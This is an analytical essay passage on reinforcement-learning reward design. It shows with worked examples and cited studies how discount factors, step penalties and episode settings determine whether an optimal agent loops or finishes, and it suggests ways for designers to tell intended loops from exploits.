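Even a small reward for each step can reverse the result. Suppose a language model receives 0.001 for every token and 1 for a correct answer. Without discounting, a 100-token method with a 90 percent chance of success earns 1.0 on average, while a 1,000-token method with an 85 percent chance earns 1.85. The longer, less accurate method therefore scores higher as the discount factor approaches 1.

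Designers also need to know how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Ayoub and colleagues define a Blackwell discount factor, above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes, and prove that it is below 1 when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Its value depends on the task and on which policies the agent can choose from. In the three-method example it is 0.971, but it would rise to about 0.997 if the quick method were right 89 percent of the time.

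For a finite collection of questions, a designer can use any γ above the largest of their Blackwell discount factors. One who doesn't know those factors has to find a suitable γ by experiment, as Ayoub and colleagues did when they trained their models.

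## Why the verdict on a loop depends on settings and not on the task

Suppose a reviewer has an environment's rewards and settings and wants to know whether a loop in it is an exploit. An obvious test is to work out the optimal policy and call the loop an exploit if that policy prefers it to finishing. The argument against this test has four premises:

1. Whether a loop is an exploit depends on what the designer wants.
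2. The test calls a loop an exploit when the optimal policy prefers it to finishing.
3. That preference can change with the discount factor, the step penalty, the time limit and the way episodes end, while the designer's wish stays the same.
4. Designers often choose these settings to make training stable or fast.

The test's result can therefore change even when the task, such as getting the boat to finish the race, stays the same. In the running example, the optimal agent loops at γ = 0.995. It finishes if the designer lowers γ to 0.98, subtracts 0.6 from the reward at each step, ends every episode after 50 steps, or sends the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal.

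The premise about training rules out the reply that a new γ makes a new task and so should get a new answer. The premise about changing preferences is only that they can change. If the goal is 38 steps away and nothing else changes, the agent loops at every γ, so the test's answer is stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong.

### A race and a patrol with identical numbers

Suppose one designer is building a boat race and another a patrol robot. Both use the running example's numbers and γ = 0.995, so the optimal policy is to loop in both cases. Under the test, both loops count as exploits, which is right for the boat but wrong for the robot. Reversing the test, so that a loop is legitimate whenever it is optimal, corrects the verdict on the robot but makes the verdict on the boat wrong.

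A more sophisticated test can't fix this. Any rule that uses only the states, transitions, rewards and settings receives the same input from both designers, so it must give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. This also applies to the zero-sum rule and to the limit as γ approaches 1. The argument only requires two people with different aims to write down the same numbers. It doesn't depend on why designers choose their settings, or on whether the optimal policy changes with those settings.

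The numbers may be evidence about the designer's aim, because a careful designer might not offer a patrol robot 100 for ending its patrol. Suppose that races and patrols are equally common, and that 20 percent of race designers but only 5 percent of patrol designers would write these numbers. The numbers then come from a race 80 percent of the time, so a reviewer who suspects an exploit has good reason to, but will be wrong one time in five. This estimate depends on knowing how designers behave, and that information comes from outside the environment.

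### When the reward function differs from the wish

A critic could instead reject the first premise and argue that the reward function defines the task. An optimal loop is then what the designer asked for, and an optimal agent can never exploit the reward function. This view is consistent, but it leaves no way to describe a designer who has a clear goal and writes rewards that favor something else.

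In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

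Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards failed to express the goal for at least one placement of the food and water. The researchers used each participant's own γ to find the optimal policy, so each failure came from the combination of reward and γ. Because all participants had the same stated goal, this is strong evidence that a reward function can differ from what its designer wants, even in a tiny environment.

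Some of the failures were loops. One participant set a reward of 0.3 per step when the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. The optimal agent stayed at the water and drank forever.

Another participant's reward function gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. The optimal agent under this function behaved correctly when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but stayed at the water when they were in opposite corners.

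In a rough calculation without discounting, the agent earns 0.5 per step until it becomes thirsty, whether it stays at the water or walks towards the food. A trip therefore gains it an extra 0.5 for each step of eating, but once thirsty, it loses 0.55 for each step of the walk back.

| Distance to the food | Expected steps of eating | Expected steps back | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
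| 9 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The same four rewards therefore express the goal on one map and favour an unwanted loop on another. The wanted behaviour is also a loop, between the water and the food, so knowing that a task should go on forever isn't always enough to tell an intended loop from an exploit.

In their comments, 83 percent of participants described ranking the states (combinations of hunger and thirst) by how good they were and assigning rewards in that order. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

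### How designers choose rewards and settings

The premise about training concerns what designers do. Booth and colleagues note that the discount factor γ is formally part of the environment, but that designers typically choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon. In their separate survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

They also tested how far a reward function's success depends on γ. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 sets of rewards for the grid at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, then ranked the sets for each γ by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. The rankings barely agreed. Their correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5.

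One set of rewards gave agents 0.1 when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents with γ = 0.8 avoided hunger for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps out of 400,000. Agents with γ = 0.99 averaged roughly 5,000 to 20,000.

Some of the disagreement between the rankings may be noise, since averages of ten runs are imprecise, which lowers the correlation. The rankings also reflect how quickly agents learned, not just which policy was optimal. The comparison over 1,000 runs is good evidence that changing γ can ruin a reward function that worked. The evidence about how often this happens is weaker, especially because it all comes from one kind of grid.

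The participants also fitted their rewards to their algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least for the easier placements. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly loose, because participants who tried more reward functions had more chances to meet it. But 97 percent of participants added rewards for partial progress, although all the available algorithms could learn from a reward for the goal alone.

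*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that people still commonly design rewards by trial and error. The coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour. In an earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between reward functions, both with and without the coefficient to help them. In the 2026 study, participants tuned rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Those who used the coefficient trained agents that succeeded more often, and they reported 30 percent less mental workload. The coefficient is calculated from a person's preferences, which supply information that the rewards and settings lack.

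Booth and colleagues recommend defining both the reward function and γ twice, once to specify the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) makes a similar division, tuning the learning settings and the weights of a shaped reward together but measuring success by a separate task objective. If a designer keeps both versions, the optimal policy for the training version shows which behavior training rewards most. Evaluating that policy under the task version shows whether a loop is an exploit.

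### When the discount factor belongs to the task

The discount factor γ can be part of the task rather than a tuning choice. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the environment (states, actions and transitions) from the task, which includes the rewards and a discount factor for each transition. A discount factor of 0 on a transition ends the episode there without a terminal state. In the running example, whether the goal ends the episode or sends the agent back to A then depends only on the discount factor of the last transition.

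On this definition, changing γ changes the task, so the test is right to change its answer. But the definition concerns the formal specification, and a specification can fail to match the designer's wish. White's own example shows this. A taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them, and it pays a penalty of 1 for most steps plus small penalties for turning. The discount factor is 0.99 except around the pickup, where White tries three rules:

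- With a factor of 0.1 at the moment of pickup, the taxi chooses an approach that saves turns later and delivers the passenger for a total of −7.7.
- With a factor of 0 at that moment, it ignores what happens after the pickup when choosing its approach, and delivers the passenger for −8.
- With a factor of 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard, it drives on and off the platform forever.

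Under the last rule, each return to the platform cancels all later penalties. Going back is worth −2.6, which is better than incurring the penalties for driving to the destination, so the passenger never arrives. All three rules still define tasks in White's sense.

#### A real chance of interruption

The reply is stronger if γ describes something that really happens. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, prove an exact link between discounting and random resets as a step in a larger argument. At each step, the agent returns to its starting state with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does. Its long-run average reward per step is then

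(1 − γ) × the discounted return without resets

The resets divide the agent's experience into independent stretches that last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A stretch continues after each step with probability γ, so its expected total reward equals the discounted return. Dividing this by the average length gives the long-run average reward per step.

At γ = 0.995, a stretch between resets lasts 200 steps on average. Looping earns 1 per step. Walking to the goal earns 95.1 per stretch, or about 0.48 per step, because the agent then waits at the goal until the next reset. These are averages of undiscounted reward. If something actually interrupts a robot once every 200 steps on average, its designer can defend γ = 0.995 as a fact about the environment.

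That defence shows which plan earns more reward, but not which plan the designer wants. If someone switches off the racing boat at random, once every 200 steps on average, circling still earns the most reward even though the boat loses the race.

The defence also depends on step length, because the same interruption rate per second gives a different γ when steps are shorter. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, warns about this and about the large effect of small changes in γ. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991, for example, increases the value of a constant reward by over 10 percent.

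Suppose the designer of the running example uses γ = 0.99 and then halves the length of each step to make the controls more precise. The loop now gives 0.5 per step and the goal is 22 steps away, so the loop's reward per second and the time needed to reach the goal are unchanged.

| Steps | γ | Loop for ever | Walk to the goal | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | loop |
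| half as long | 0.99 | 50 | 81.0 | finish |
| half as long | 0.995 | 99.7 | 90.0 | loop |

If each time step is halved, the designer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995, to keep the same interruption rate. A designer who leaves γ at 0.99 accidentally doubles the rate, and the optimal agent switches from looping to finishing.

#### A real preference about time

A designer may also prefer earlier rewards. Georgiev and colleagues otherwise object to discounting but accept that it might be reasonable in very unpredictable settings such as financial markets.

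Pitis asks what kind of discounting follows from rational preferences. His seven axioms require, for example, that a preference between two plans doesn't reverse once the agent has taken the first step they share. The axioms lead to a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. A designer who defends a fixed γ as a preference therefore needs a further reason for discounting every step at the same rate.

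Pitis also proves that for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, some reward function makes the designer's preferred policy optimal and gives it the right value. That function's reward for an action is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally, minus γ times the value of the next state.

Suppose the race designer values finishing at 100 from A and from every state on the way, and values wasting one step in the loop before leaving at 90. Two of the possible reward functions are:

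| γ | Reward for staying in A | Reward for each of the first ten steps of the walk | Reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.995 | −9.5 | 0.5 | 100 |

In both rows, finishing is optimal and wasting a step lowers the return by 10, although the loop gives 20 per step in one row and loses 9.5 in the other. But if the designer writes the rewards for γ = 0.7 and then trains with γ = 0.995, looping is worth 4,000 and finishing only 388. The rewards and γ express what the designer wants only when taken together. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list "misalignment by discounting" as a separate topic from misalignment by trial-and-error design.

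The discount factor γ is part of the task if the designer can trace it to a failure rate or an interest rate, would keep it when switching algorithms, and would use it to score the finished agent. It is a tuning choice if the designer picked it because training went well with it and scores the agent by its success rate. The same distinction separates a step penalty that represents fuel from one that speeds up exploration, and a contest that really lasts 50 steps from a simulation that restarts after 50 for convenience.

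### What would settle a particular case

The most direct remedy is to define success without referring to the training rewards. For the boat, success could be its finishing position. In the grid with food and water, it was the number of steps without hunger, which immediately exposes the loop at the water. Booth and colleagues caution that many tasks have no success measure that is easy to write down.

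Knowing whether the task is supposed to end also lets us distinguish the race from the patrol, but not the loop at the water from the loop between water and food.

Demonstrations can show where an expert goes and whether the expert stops, but they need a label for why each one ended. A recording of a patrol may end after 500 steps only because someone stopped recording.

Demonstrations can also show whether the γ used in training matches the expert's own, if the rewards are known and the expert acts optimally. An expert who finishes in the running example must have a γ between 0.715 and 0.989. If the same expert also finishes when the goal is 30 steps away, the range narrows to between about 0.940 and 0.984, which rules out a training value of 0.99. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this approach in simulations with up to 100 states. They observed an agent's optimal policies as the rewards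 and transitions changed over 20 stages, and narrowed its γ to ranges such as 0.87 to 0.91 when the true value was 0.9.

#### Stating what has to recur

A formal specification can distinguish the race from the patrol exactly. Linear temporal logic, for example, describes sequences of states using operators such as "eventually" and "always". In the race, the boat must eventually reach the goal, while in the patrol, the robot must always eventually return to A, which means that it returns infinitely often.

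Turning the second statement into rewards by giving 1 for each return favors frequent returns over reliable ones. Suppose one patrol route returns every 10 steps but carries a single 10 percent risk, at the outset, of trapping the robot for good, while another returns every 100 steps and never fails. The expected average reward per step is 0.09 for the risky route and 0.01 for the safe one, so a far-sighted agent chooses the risky route.

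A known construction avoids this by discounting only when the robot returns. Each return gives a reward of 1 − b and multiplies all later rewards by b, where b is slightly below 1. The steps in between have no discount. If the robot returns infinitely often, its total is

(1 − b)(1 + b + b² + …) = 1

however long each round takes. If it returns only n times, the total is 1 − bⁿ, which approaches 0 as b approaches 1. The expected return therefore approaches the probability that the patrol goes on forever, which is 0.9 for the risky route and 1 for the safe one.

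The designer still has to choose a setting. A robot that returns 50 times and then stops still gets 0.39 at b = 0.99, and 0.05 at b = 0.999. But the specification determines what the setting is for, and the designer can raise b until the optimal policy stops changing. The two designers who wrote identical numbers would also now write different ones, because the patrol designer would reward returns to A in this way and give nothing for the dock, while the race designer would reward only the goal.

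### Checking where the optimal plan changes

Whatever information is available about the designer's wish, it is worth recomputing the optimal policy over a range of settings and reporting where it changes. For the running example with a common γ of 0.99, changing one setting at a time gives:

| Setting | Value used | Finishing is optimal when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | between 0.715 and 0.9888 |
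| Loop reward | 1 | below 0.904 |
| Finishing reward | 100 | above 110.6 |
| Step penalty | 0 | above 0.107 |
| Time limit, treated as a real ending | none | from 11 to 233 steps |
| Value of the terminal state | 0 | above 10.7 |
| What the goal does | ends the episode | sending the agent back |

The time-limit row compares only looping throughout with leaving at once. The agent loops at the values used, but a small change to the setting in almost any row would make it finish. The designer of a race can use the table to find possible fixes, while the designer of a patrol can use it to see which changes would break the patrol.

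Changing one setting at a time can miss how settings interact. A step penalty of 0.107 is enough to make finishing the task beat the loop at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.995 the designer needs about 0.55. A designer who might change both the penalty and the discount factor should vary them together.

For small problems, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give a method that finds the thresholds for γ exactly. It compares the current policy with every policy that differs from it in a single state. Each comparison gives a polynomial equation in γ whose solutions are the possible thresholds. In the running example, comparing staying in A with leaving gives the thresholds of 0.715 and 0.989. Trying a few values of γ instead can miss a narrow range where finishing wins. For a goal 37 steps away, that range is between about 0.970 and 0.976, and looping wins at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

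Designers can rarely solve larger problems exactly. But with one recording of the agent circling and one of it finishing, they can add more laps to the first and recalculate both returns for any γ or step penalty without retraining the agent. This comparison can miss a third plan with a higher return than either.

The range of γ to test depends on where the setting came from. If the designer chose γ by tuning, the range should include every value they would have accepted. If γ was estimated from a measured interruption rate, the range should cover the uncertainty in that estimate. Five interruptions in 1,000 steps give an estimate of 0.995, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.988 to 0.998, which includes the threshold of 0.9888 above which looping is optimal. With 50 interruptions in 10,000 steps, the interval narrows to about 0.993 to 0.996, and looping is optimal throughout.
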